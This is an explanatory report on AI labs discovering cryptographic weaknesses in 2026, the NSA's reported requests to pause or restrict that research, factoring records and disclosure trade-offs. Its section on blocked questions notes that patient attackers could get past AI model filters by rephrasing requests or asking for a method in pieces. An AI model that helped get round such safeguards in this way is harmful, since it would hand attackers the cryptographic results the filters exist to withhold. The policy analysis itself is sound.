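Aaronson had heard about Google's result before the announcement, and it reminded him of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer, although researchers had been openly publishing the latest fission results only a year earlier. Aaronson wondered whether quantum computing was about to reach the same point, where researchers stop publishing such results.

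The comparison is a serious challenge to a field used to publishing everything. Physicists in 1939 had good reasons for openness, and those reasons were still sound in 1940, but the possible consequences of publishing had become much worse. Babbush and colleagues make a related criticism of their own field. They write that researchers gain prestige by improving quantum attacks but regard it as taboo to discuss what the attacks would do. Researchers who avoid discussing consequences could easily fail to notice when they should stop publishing.

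Cryptographers whom Aaronson respects strongly disagreed with the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question, and that the answer was to publish. If that frightened people still using vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps those people needed to be frightened. Aaronson doubted that Google's circuits would stay secret for long.

Users of elliptic curves can protect themselves by switching to post-quantum systems, whereas no city in 1940 could install a defence against an atomic bomb. A warning can therefore do these users a lot of good. As Google said, this is a stronger argument for publishing the estimate than for publishing the circuit. A warning doesn't help the owners of lost bitcoin keys or people who depend on hardware that nobody can update.

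One reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that Frisch and Peierls were hiding the fact that a bomb was possible. The reader thought the German physicist Werner Heisenberg could easily have repeated their calculation, but never believed that such a bomb could work. On this view, the secret lasted because a capable rival did not know there was anything worth finding. Google told its rivals there was something to find when it published the number of qubits needed for an attack, which is the closest equivalent to the critical mass of uranium. If Google had followed the example of 1940, it would have kept that estimate secret too, and defenders would have had no warning.

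Both weapons need an industrial effort that only governments and big companies can afford. An organisation that can build a machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits can also hire people to design a circuit, which took one academic about two months, so withholding the circuit would hardly slow it down. Secrecy would be more useful against an intruder who gained access to someone else's machine, but only if the circuit stayed secret until such a machine existed.

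Meanwhile, other researchers were publishing ways to shrink the quantum computer needed for an attack. In the same week as Google's announcement, a group including Caltech researchers published an error-correction method for neutral atoms. According to Long and colleagues, the group estimated that about 26,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key within days. The group assumed different hardware from Google's, and its attack would be too slow to intercept a bitcoin payment before it was confirmed. But for an attacker who could wait that long, the method would save far more physical qubits than anything Google was withholding.

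The comparison would fit better if someone found a way to break a widely used system with ordinary computers. Even a two-month delay might then protect many people, if somebody told them which system to replace.

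## AI labs and the NSA, summer to December 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. They told the US government and kept the details secret. Both companies have confirmed this publicly. Most of what the public knows about the NSA's response, including its request that the labs stop such research, comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

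### From publication to private reports

Anthropic was still publishing its attacks on 28 July, when it posted *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes two attacks that Anthropic researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other worked against shortened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher with a shared secret key. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting anyone's messages at risk.

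The labs kept their later findings secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The labs said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They declined to give exact dates.

VandeHei's Axios article, published the next day, dates the private talks to the summer. The labs spoke to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. According to VandeHei, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He leaves unclear whether they needed that power to run an attack or to have AI models search for a better one, and a pause in research would prevent only the search.

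### Who paused

The fullest account of the pause is a Reuters story of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), The Information had already reported a pause at OpenAI, and the *New York Times* had reported pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody had reported one at Google.

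| Account | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 30 November | Not covered | Not covered | Paused recently |
| *New York Times*, 3 December | Paused at the NSA's request | Not covered | Paused at the NSA's request |
| Joint statement, 5 December | No mention of a pause | Took no part | No mention of a pause |
| VandeHei, 6 December | Unclear whether all the labs paused | Unclear whether all the labs paused | Unclear whether all the labs paused |
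| Reuters, 6 December | On hold since October | Near standstill since November | Paused, no month given |

Only one of the two people who spoke to Reuters gave the October date for Anthropic. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred the news agency to the joint statement.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "pause". According to a summary on Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the NSA also asked the companies to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. If a few people carried on while everyone else stopped, one source could reasonably say a lab had paused and another could doubt it.

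Writers also differ on how much pressure the NSA applied. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, calls the request an order. He says it came just before the NSA's public warning of 2 December, but he also says Anthropic had stopped in October. Both dates can be right only if the agency followed an earlier request with a firmer instruction, and he gives no evidence that it did. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian wrote that the NSA had "already shut down" the labs' research (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Both writers relied on the Reuters story, whose sources described only a request.

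Anthropic published some research during its reported pause. On 16 November, about a month into the pause, it gave several outside cryptographers a set of new results on lattices, and it published them two weeks later. It may have finished the work before October, or the pause may not have covered lattices.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. An internal Claude model found the results, and a computer has checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. This check makes a mistake like the one that invalidated Yilei Chen's lattice algorithm in 2024 much less likely.

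The attack concerns structured lattices. A lattice system has to describe its grid of points, which usually takes a large square table of numbers. Designers can save space by deriving each row from the one above. Each number moves one place to the right, and the last moves to the front with its sign changed, so 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes −2, 3, 1, 4. Two more rows complete a table of 16 numbers, but a user has to store only the first four. The main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, combine several larger tables of this type. The saving makes them efficient, but the pattern also gives an attacker something to exploit.

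Anthropic's algorithm runs on a quantum computer in "quasi-polynomial" time. Every earlier attack on these systems took exponential time, meaning that doubling the size of the lattice roughly squares the work. The work grows much more slowly in quasi-polynomial time, although it eventually outgrows any fixed power of the lattice's size.

An attack whose running time grows more slowly than an older attack's can still be useless at the sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose an old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2 to the power *n*/4 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power *d*³ steps, where *d* is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to *n*. A lattice of size 1,024 takes ten doublings, so the new attack needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while the old one needs 2²⁵⁶.

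| Size of lattice | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 8,192 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2²¹⁹⁷ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps |

The new attack is far too slow to be practical at the smallest size. It becomes faster than the old one only between the second and third sizes, where neither attack can be carried out.

Anthropic's real attack has the same limitation, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel found that using the attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible, and called the scale "galactic". Keegan Ryan, who had forged the proof about Google's circuits in April, also concluded in *Answering your questions about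 Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

The attack does weaken one possible defence, which is to make the lattices bigger. Designers would normally do this if someone later found a practical way into these systems, but CIRG warned that it would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know if they can make it need less computation at the lattice sizes people use.

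CIRG still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the existing ones with far fewer resources. It recommended using the highest security level each application could support, and combining systems based on different kinds of mathematics so that one discovery would not defeat them all. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Anthropic had reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them.

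The panel welcomed such research by AI labs, provided that they disclosed the results responsibly. Because its members had the papers, they were able to tell users, on the day the attack became public, which systems it affected, roughly how much it would cost and what to do about it.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days later the government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

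The NSA used stronger language in its own press release the same day. It told operators of National Security Systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their migration immediately. It said the discoveries, together with the existing danger from quantum computers, presented "a significant threat".

The difference in tone probably reflects the audience. Someone who records a classified message today may still want to read it in 20 years. The agency also worried about equipment that checks software updates with a signature method built into its hardware. If that method fails, the owner may have to replace the device. So a slow-moving threat is urgent for buyers of such equipment, even if shoppers and bank customers are in no immediate danger.

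Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the government's call for a faster migration. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the three AI companies had expected and that they were pleased. In this respect at least, the agency did its protective duty by telling people to replace systems that it might have preferred its foreign targets to keep.

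NIST (2026) followed late on 3 December with a short statement that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to speed up their migration and, according to Soghoian, promised a faster timetable for retiring the older systems. He pointed out that NIST seemed to mean the published lattice papers, not the secret findings, and that it named no algorithm. Civilians who rely on NIST's standards therefore could not tell from the statement which standard had a problem.

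On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the secret weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

### What the secret weakness might be

Several people have tried to work out which system is affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his post and a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

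In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the NSA's new guidance with its standing recommendations. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger curve might still serve as a stopgap. His conclusion is an educated guess. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the guidance as an instruction to remove methods that the government had not approved for its own use, including some that secure websites, so the NSA may have been enforcing an old rule.

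Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken. This supports Valsorda's guess, though Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

The best known attack on such a curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key. The discovery of such an attack would fit what Schneier heard, what VandeHei reported and what the government said. It would also explain the urgency, because researchers who find one improvement often find more.

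The companies' own plans suggest that the problem is serious. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weakness is, had expected their migration to take several more years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to migrate critical systems sooner, even though rushing costs money and risks failures.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. Few outsiders could judge whether he was right. Wheatley reports that bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value. In March, Google had tried to avoid this kind of alarm.

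Soghoian worried most that frightened organisations would replace their cryptography without enough testing and bring down important services. He understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. He wanted the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk. These cryptographers might be able to name the affected system without describing the attack, as NIST did with SHA-0. But few products used SHA-0. Naming a curve that protects much of the web would show every capable attacker where to look, and engineers could not replace the curve in a few months.

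### The orders of June 2026

The government already had ways to put pressure on AI companies. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. (It is separate from Executive Order 14412, also signed that month, which concerns the migration to post-quantum cryptography.)

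On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis of these events, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back "several" models and compares its methods to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models, so it is unclear whether he knows of cases beyond the public ones.

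These events are a better precedent for controlling products than for controlling research. The Commerce Department can plausibly treat a model that customers use over the internet as an export, but a theorem that a company intends to publish is much harder to bring under the same rules. The 30-day framework also applies to models approaching release, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI found the secret weaknesses with unreleased models, which a lab can use internally without planning to release them.

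The June withdrawal nevertheless helps explain why a lab might accept an informal request. Anthropic had just lost 19 days of sales of its best products. In 1989, Xerox reportedly dropped a paper because it feared losing one customer. An AI company that refuses the NSA has to consider that officials could delay its next model, even if nobody threatens to.

### Security clearances for researchers

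According to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies three proposed rules. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

Under one proposal, people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. A clearance is permission to see government secrets, granted after a background check. Companies routinely accept this condition when they take on secret government work, but the government has rarely imposed it on theoretical science.

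A contract is the simplest way to make the rule binding. The NSA could pay a lab to study code-breaking, or supply secret material for the project, and classify the results. Only companies that wanted the contract would have to agree. The government cannot simply classify discoveries from research that a lab funds itself.

Export law could keep some foreign nationals away from unpublished code-breaking technology, but it could not exclude an American who lacked a clearance. A general clearance requirement would probably need an act of Congress. It would face a serious First Amendment challenge because it would require people to get official permission to do mathematics.

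The rule would affect foreign staff most, because the government usually gives clearances only to citizens. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. The labs would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to Americans. The rule would not affect professors without a contract or laboratories outside the United States.

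### A first look at findings

The NSA is also considering requiring companies to show it significant AI-backed code-breaking results before anyone else sees them. This resembles the voluntary review of cryptography papers that it began in 1981, except that the new review would involve only a handful of companies and might be mandatory.

If the company only has to send the NSA a copy of its result when it publishes, the rule is a duty to report. If it has to wait for the agency's reply before publishing, the rule works as a prior restraint, and the courts would expect a short deadline and a way to challenge a refusal. Reuters' sources did not give enough detail to tell which version the NSA wants.

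If the government wanted only to make labs report their findings, it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand certain information from industry. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used that law to make developers of the most powerful models report safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court had settled how far the law extends. Officials could also extend the 30-day framework to research findings, but the framework is voluntary, and a contract would again be the surest way to require reporting.

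Secrecy orders would be little help, because a lab with a new attack has no need to seek a patent.

Anthropic and OpenAI already give the NSA something close to a first look, since they report weaknesses in systems that people use. A binding rule would mainly affect companies unwilling to cooperate and results that seemed harmless. It would not cover a mathematician who found an attack with a downloaded model, unless Congress extended it to individuals. As more people use such models for research, the companies' findings may make up a smaller share of what the NSA needs to see.

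### Limits on commercial users

The third proposal would make it harder for customers to use commercial AI models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they were already strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

A company needs no legal power to make its products refuse certain requests. The government's strongest means of compelling an unwilling company is probably export control. The Commerce Department could restrict foreign access to a model unless the company blocked certain uses, much as it forced Anthropic's withdrawal in June. It is less clear that export law could limit what Americans ask at home. A company could also argue that a rule about mathematical questions interferes with its customers' right to receive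 information.

This rule would affect many more people than the other rules would, including engineers who test their own products for flaws. It would not apply to people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the developer cannot see or refuse their requests.

The companies would also have trouble deciding what to refuse. A request to recover someone's key is easy to recognise, but a number theory student with no interest in codes might ask for a faster way to count points on a curve. In the 1980s Boak and Davida, though on opposite sides, agreed that nobody could clearly separate code-breaking mathematics from the rest. Refusing every doubtful question would obstruct ordinary research, while looser safeguards would let a patient attacker ask for the method in pieces.

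### The fear of theft

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. He notes that the labs are responsible for their own security. The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause, because nobody can steal a discovery that a lab has not made. Finding an attack may take the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, but the result could fit in a short document. A thief could skip that work and secretly use the attack against organisations that have not yet migrated.

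The argument also avoids a mistake that Inman's critics found in the 1970s. He worried about published papers, but defenders could learn as much from them as attackers could. Here the danger is that one foreign government gets a result nobody else has seen.

However, a pause does not protect what the labs have already found, whereas restricting access does. The companies say they have restricted access and tightened security around their most capable models. A pause may also mislead the government about how much time it has. If the known weakness is the first step towards a practical attack, officials need to know how many steps remain, but the researchers best able to find out have reportedly stopped looking.

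Security clearances also give only partial protection against theft. They may help a company avoid hiring a spy, but they will not stop an intruder who breaks into its network. Strict rules for storing secret work might stop the intruder if the NSA attached them to the clearances.

### Who should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government had such a strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how the work was done and "who sees what when".

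Altman has a reasonable point about authority. The government knows which of its own systems are exposed and may know what foreign code-breakers have achieved. A company knows neither, and it has commercial reasons to publish an impressive result or hide an embarrassing one. Voters can remove a government that handles such secrets badly, but they have no say in who runs OpenAI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, made a milder version of the argument when he called cooperation with the companies "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

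But officials have so far made these decisions through private requests. Voters cannot judge a policy that the NSA has not announced, and courts have no order to review if there was only a request. Altman's argument would support a published law with deadlines and outside review better than it supports the present arrangement. He also treats the government as having a single interest, although the NSA's two duties can conflict.

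Soghoian told Reuters that, with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." In a post, he asked whether the agency had known about the weaknesses before the labs found them. If it had, it may have been reading messages that depended on the affected system. It might then have wanted a pause so that it could keep reading them for longer, as well as to protect Americans. The warning of 2 December counts against this suspicion, since it encourages everybody to abandon the system. But the NSA could have known for years and issued the warning only when AI companies were about to make the secret worthless, and only people with access to classified information can say whether it did.

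### Discoveries that others can repeat

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, wants researchers to disclose such results carefully without slowing their work. She argued in a 4 December article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day to defend testing what their own models can do.

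Her position allows for considerable secrecy. A lab could report a flaw privately, let engineers replace the affected system, and publish the method later. But she opposes stopping the search, because the flaw exists whether or not an American looks for it. The timetable is difficult, as it was for Google in March, because people may still rely on elliptic curves many years from now.

Soghoian put the objection more bluntly, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, so the rules would restrain only those already reporting their findings to the US government.

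The history of secret cryptanalysis only partly supports him. Differential cryptanalysis showed that a government can keep a mathematical secret for a long time when few others are looking. But in 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other. If they found the same ones, the first company had a very short lead.

An official could answer that nobody is trying to monopolise mathematics, and that the NSA needs only to delay the few organisations with models good enough to make these discoveries. For now, the leading ones are American. The delay could work while foreign models remain behind, which one of Reuters' sources suggested might be only about 90 days in China's case. It would then be useful only if people used the time to replace the weak system.

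Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that American consumers, businesses and the government would be more exposed if restrictions kept researchers from looking for vulnerabilities. His argument is strongest for the new post-quantum standards, because the whole migration depends on them. Valsorda was somewhat reassured that AI labs had examined these standards and found nothing worse than the lattice attack. That reassurance is limited, because a lab that found something worse might not publish it. It will also become less useful over time if the labs have stopped looking.

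## How controls could change the pace of AI-assisted security research

A rule that keeps attacks away from foreign governments can also slow the people who protect everyone else. It affects how quickly researchers discover attacks and how quickly adversaries acquire them, whether by reading, stealing or doing the research themselves. It also affects how quickly defenders replace the systems at risk, and how quickly other experts check whether a claimed attack is real and whether the replacements are any better. A control is useful if it delays adversaries more than it delays defenders.

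### The factoring records of September 2026

In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number called RSA-250. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that the computation took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. The team used tens of thousands of machines for a few months.

That record stood for six and a half years, and then two people beat it 16 days apart. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 with the help of Devin, his company's coding agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 on 19 September with Claude.

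Both used the number field sieve, the same method as the 2020 team. A simpler relative of it can factor 1,649:

1. Square numbers just above the square root of 1,649, and keep the remainders after division by 1,649. The squares of 41, 42 and 43 leave 32, 115 and 200.
2. Keep only the remainders built entirely from very small primes. 32 is 2⁵ and 200 is 2³ × 5², so both stay. 115 is 5 × 23, so it goes. This step is the sieving.
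3. Look for remainders that multiply to a perfect square. 32 × 200 = 6,400, which is 80².
4. Multiply the matching starting numbers. 41 × 43 leaves the remainder 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
5. Their difference, 114² − 80², is therefore a multiple of 1,649. It equals 34 × 194. The number 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 194 shares the factor 97.

For RSA-260, the sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct results, and the third step needed a table with about 656 million rows, according to kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The whole job took about 4,900 days of computing time on a single GPU, the kind of chip that also runs AI models, and three quarters of that time went to sieving. The main calculation took around two weeks, and Lu put the equivalent cost of the job at about $414,000.

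The Devin agents helped write and speed up the GPU code, adjust the settings and organise the runs. Lu stressed that he had no new mathematical attack. He estimated that the work made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods. Scientific American at first reported that he seemingly used no AI, so early accounts of how much an agent contributed deserve some caution.

Weis also used AI to adapt existing software. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, a little over twice as much computing as Lu's. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, an 896-bit number needs about 2.6 times as much work as an 862-bit one, so if the two men used similar chips, Weis gained mainly by using more of them. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis's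 chips would otherwise have been idle.

The 2,048-bit keys in common use are still safe from this method. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, estimates that they are about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Old 1,024-bit keys are in more danger. By the same formula, they are about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, which suggests that factoring one would take roughly 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs might do that in a month or two. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them.

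A pause at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would not have prevented the first of the September records, because Lu worked for a different company. The software he started from was public, and anyone with enough money can rent GPUs. Preventing the record would also have deprived defenders of information. Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, told SciTechDaily that researchers need regular records to keep their advice on key sizes up to date.

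### The time it takes to check a result

Lu and Weis sped up a known method, while Anthropic's July attack on a shortened version of AES was closer to original research. The model worked much faster on that attack than the people checking it. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a LessWrong post, Claude Mythos Preview found the main idea in about three days and refined it over the next few days. Anthropic's researchers then spent hundreds of hours validating the claim and preparing the paper. For one person working full-time, 400 hours would take ten weeks.

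Some results take almost no work to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the two prime factors, which anyone with suitable software can multiply in a fraction of a second. Anthropic's lattice papers came with computer-checked proofs, but the outside panel still had them for two weeks before publishing its judgment of what they meant for real systems. Where people are the slowest part of the process, a rule that excludes some of them can delay a result more than a rule that slows the model.

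People also contributed to the July discovery by pushing the model to keep working, because it tended to treat the problem as impossible. In the prompts Anthropic published, a researcher wrote that "the whole point is to find something better than existing approaches".

Announcing a weakness while hiding the method can still help others find the method, because people try harder when they believe a problem can be solved. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A public warning gives a foreign team with a similar model a reason to keep prompting it, and the team may need little more than that.

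### Two months lost and a 90-day lead

The only public estimate of the time lost comes from a Reuters story carried by Geo News. In it, an unnamed person said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. The person also said that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones.

The "nearly two months" is roughly the length of the pause itself, which reportedly began in October, so the figures do not show that Anthropic has lost two thirds of its lead. Nobody has said what Anthropic would have found in that time, and it published its lattice papers during the pause. The person also described frustration among researchers at the labs, and may share it.

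The 90-day figure is weaker still. Reuters does not say who made the estimates or how. They concern the general ability of AI models, but a Chinese laboratory could find a particular weakness sooner if it put more specialists on the problem, or much later if it wasn't looking for it. The American labs also used unreleased models, which may be further ahead than the released ones that outsiders can compare.

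A pause slows discovery at the labs that observe it and leaves thieves nothing new to steal. Defenders can keep replacing their systems, but they learn less about how urgent that work is. If the pause covers research on the post-quantum standards, those standards are checked less thoroughly. The NSA could avoid this by exempting such research, but it is not publicly known whether it has.

### Excluding foreign cryptographers

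If researchers needed a US security clearance, projects could continue, but with fewer people. AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, though there is no public count of how many work on cryptography. Judging by the field's history, the loss could be large. Biham, Shamir, Wang, Stevens, Castryck and Decru all made major attacks public while working outside the United States, and few of them could have expected to get an American clearance.

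The effect on adversaries is harder to judge. Screening might keep out a spy, but a foreign cryptographer who loses access to her own results still remembers them. She can no longer correct or extend the work for her employer, and she has a new reason to take a job in another country. The rule would then slow American discovery and might speed up discovery elsewhere.

Controls would affect defenders mainly by weakening checks on research, since experts without clearances could not examine the secret results. Castro gives the example of the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting government agencies recover the keys. The NSA's own experts had designed the system, but an outside computer scientist, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw. The chip worked only if each message carried a valid-looking data field for the authorities, but the validity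 check was only 16 bits long. A user could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and the authorities would then be unable to recover the key.

Clipper was a finished design, and Blaze could test it without seeing any secret mathematics. The labs could get some of the benefit of outside testing by giving a few trusted foreign experts access to each result, as Anthropic did with its lattice papers. A strict clearance rule would forbid this, or at least require an exemption each time.

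### Waiting for a first look

If the NSA only wanted to read results before anyone else, research could continue at full speed. The delay for defenders would depend on what a lab could tell people while it waited. Under a 60-day limit like the one in Adleman's 1980 grant, a lab might warn affected companies on the first day and withhold only the method, so defenders could start work immediately. If the lab had to stay silent until the agency replied, they would start up to two months late.

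NSA mathematicians could also save time by spotting mistakes, if they were free to explain them. But if the agency already knew of a better attack, it might have to give an unhelpful answer or none.

Each extra reader is another possible source of a leak. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that most experts believe came from the NSA, and a month later the WannaCry outbreak used one of them to disable computers around the world. Giving the government a first look at a result would therefore reduce the risk that a company publishes it carelessly, but add some risk that someone steals it from the government. Whether the overall risk falls depends on whether the company or the government guards the result better, which outsiders cannot compare.

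### What blocked questions cost

Unlike a pause, limits on commercial users would leave the labs free to search for weaknesses and would mostly affect everyone else. They would slow attackers who depend on a rented model, but also companies that test their own products, engineers who are replacing old cryptography, and academics who want to check a lab's claim.

There is very little evidence on how controls affect the pace of AI-assisted security research. *Интернет готовился к квантовой угрозе* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report about Claude and RSA, describes one mathematical query that triggered a switch to a less powerful model. One case does not show how often such switches happen, and no lab has published a rate for cryptography questions.

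Even an accurate filter could block many more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose users ask a million questions about cryptography, and 100 of them come from attackers. A filter that stops 95 per cent of the attackers' questions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others would block 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A lab might accept that if one of the 95 would have led to a practical attack on banks. The filter would be harder to justify if attackers could rephrase their questions or use a downloaded model.

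Switching to a weaker model is milder than refusing, because the user still gets an answer. But a tester who does not notice the switch may conclude that a product is safe when the weaker model has missed a flaw. The lab should at least tell the tester that it has switched models. It could also verify professional testers and give them fuller access, though small companies and independent researchers would probably find it harder to qualify.

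Lu's record shows how hard it would be to draw the line. Much of what he needed from his agents was faster GPU code. A filter for attacks on RSA might catch an open request to speed up a factoring program, but it would probably miss the attack if someone asked to speed up a single routine without saying what it was for.

### How long people remain exposed

A simple model can compare publication, warnings and silence. It starts when a researcher finds an attack. Defenders need *M* months to migrate after they hear of the danger. An adversary needs *E* months to build a working attack once it knows the method. If the researcher withholds the method, someone rediscovers it after *R* months. Exposure is the time between the first working attack and the end of migration.

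Suppose, with invented numbers, that *M* is 36, *E* is 6 and *R* is 2.

- **Full publication.** The adversary has an attack in month 6, and defenders finish in month 36. Exposure is *M* − *E*, or 30 months.
- **A warning without the method.** The adversary has to rediscover the method first, so its attack is ready in month 8. Exposure is *M* − *R* − *E*, or 28 months.
- **Silence, followed by public rediscovery.** Defenders hear of the danger in month 2 and finish in month 38. The attack is ready in month 8, so exposure is again 30 months.
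- **Silence, followed by secret rediscovery.** The attack is still ready in month 8, but defenders do not know they should start. If they find out 18 months after the adversary did, they finish in month 56 and exposure is 48 months.

Now let *R* be 190 months, close to the 16 years that differential cryptanalysis may have stayed out of public view.

| Policy | Exposure if *R* = 2 | Exposure if *R* = 190 |
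|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 30 months | 30 months |
| Warning, method withheld | 28 months | None |
| Silence, public rediscovery | 30 months | 30 months, starting in month 196 |
| Silence, secret rediscovery, defenders learn 18 months later | 48 months | 48 months, starting in month 196 |

Withholding the method therefore helps very little when others can find it quickly, and a great deal when they cannot. With these numbers, a warning removes all the exposure if *R* is at least 30 months. Silence only postpones the problem, but a long delay helps to some extent because owners may replace the weak system for other reasons in the meantime.

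A pause can help or hurt. Suppose a foreign lab will find the flaw on its own in month 3, and defenders will not start until an American lab warns them. Without a pause, the warning comes in month 0, the attack is ready in month 9, and exposure lasts 27 months. A two-month pause delays the warning but not the foreign lab, so exposure rises to 29 months.

Now suppose that spies steal the American finding on the day the lab makes it, and that defenders are already migrating. Without a pause, exposure is 30 months, as with full publication. A two-month pause means the spies get the method two months later while the migration continues, so exposure falls to 28 months. In the earlier case, the same pause lengthened exposure by two months. Officials who fear theft and critics who expect foreign rediscovery can therefore both be reasoning correctly from different assumptions.

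### What the model leaves out

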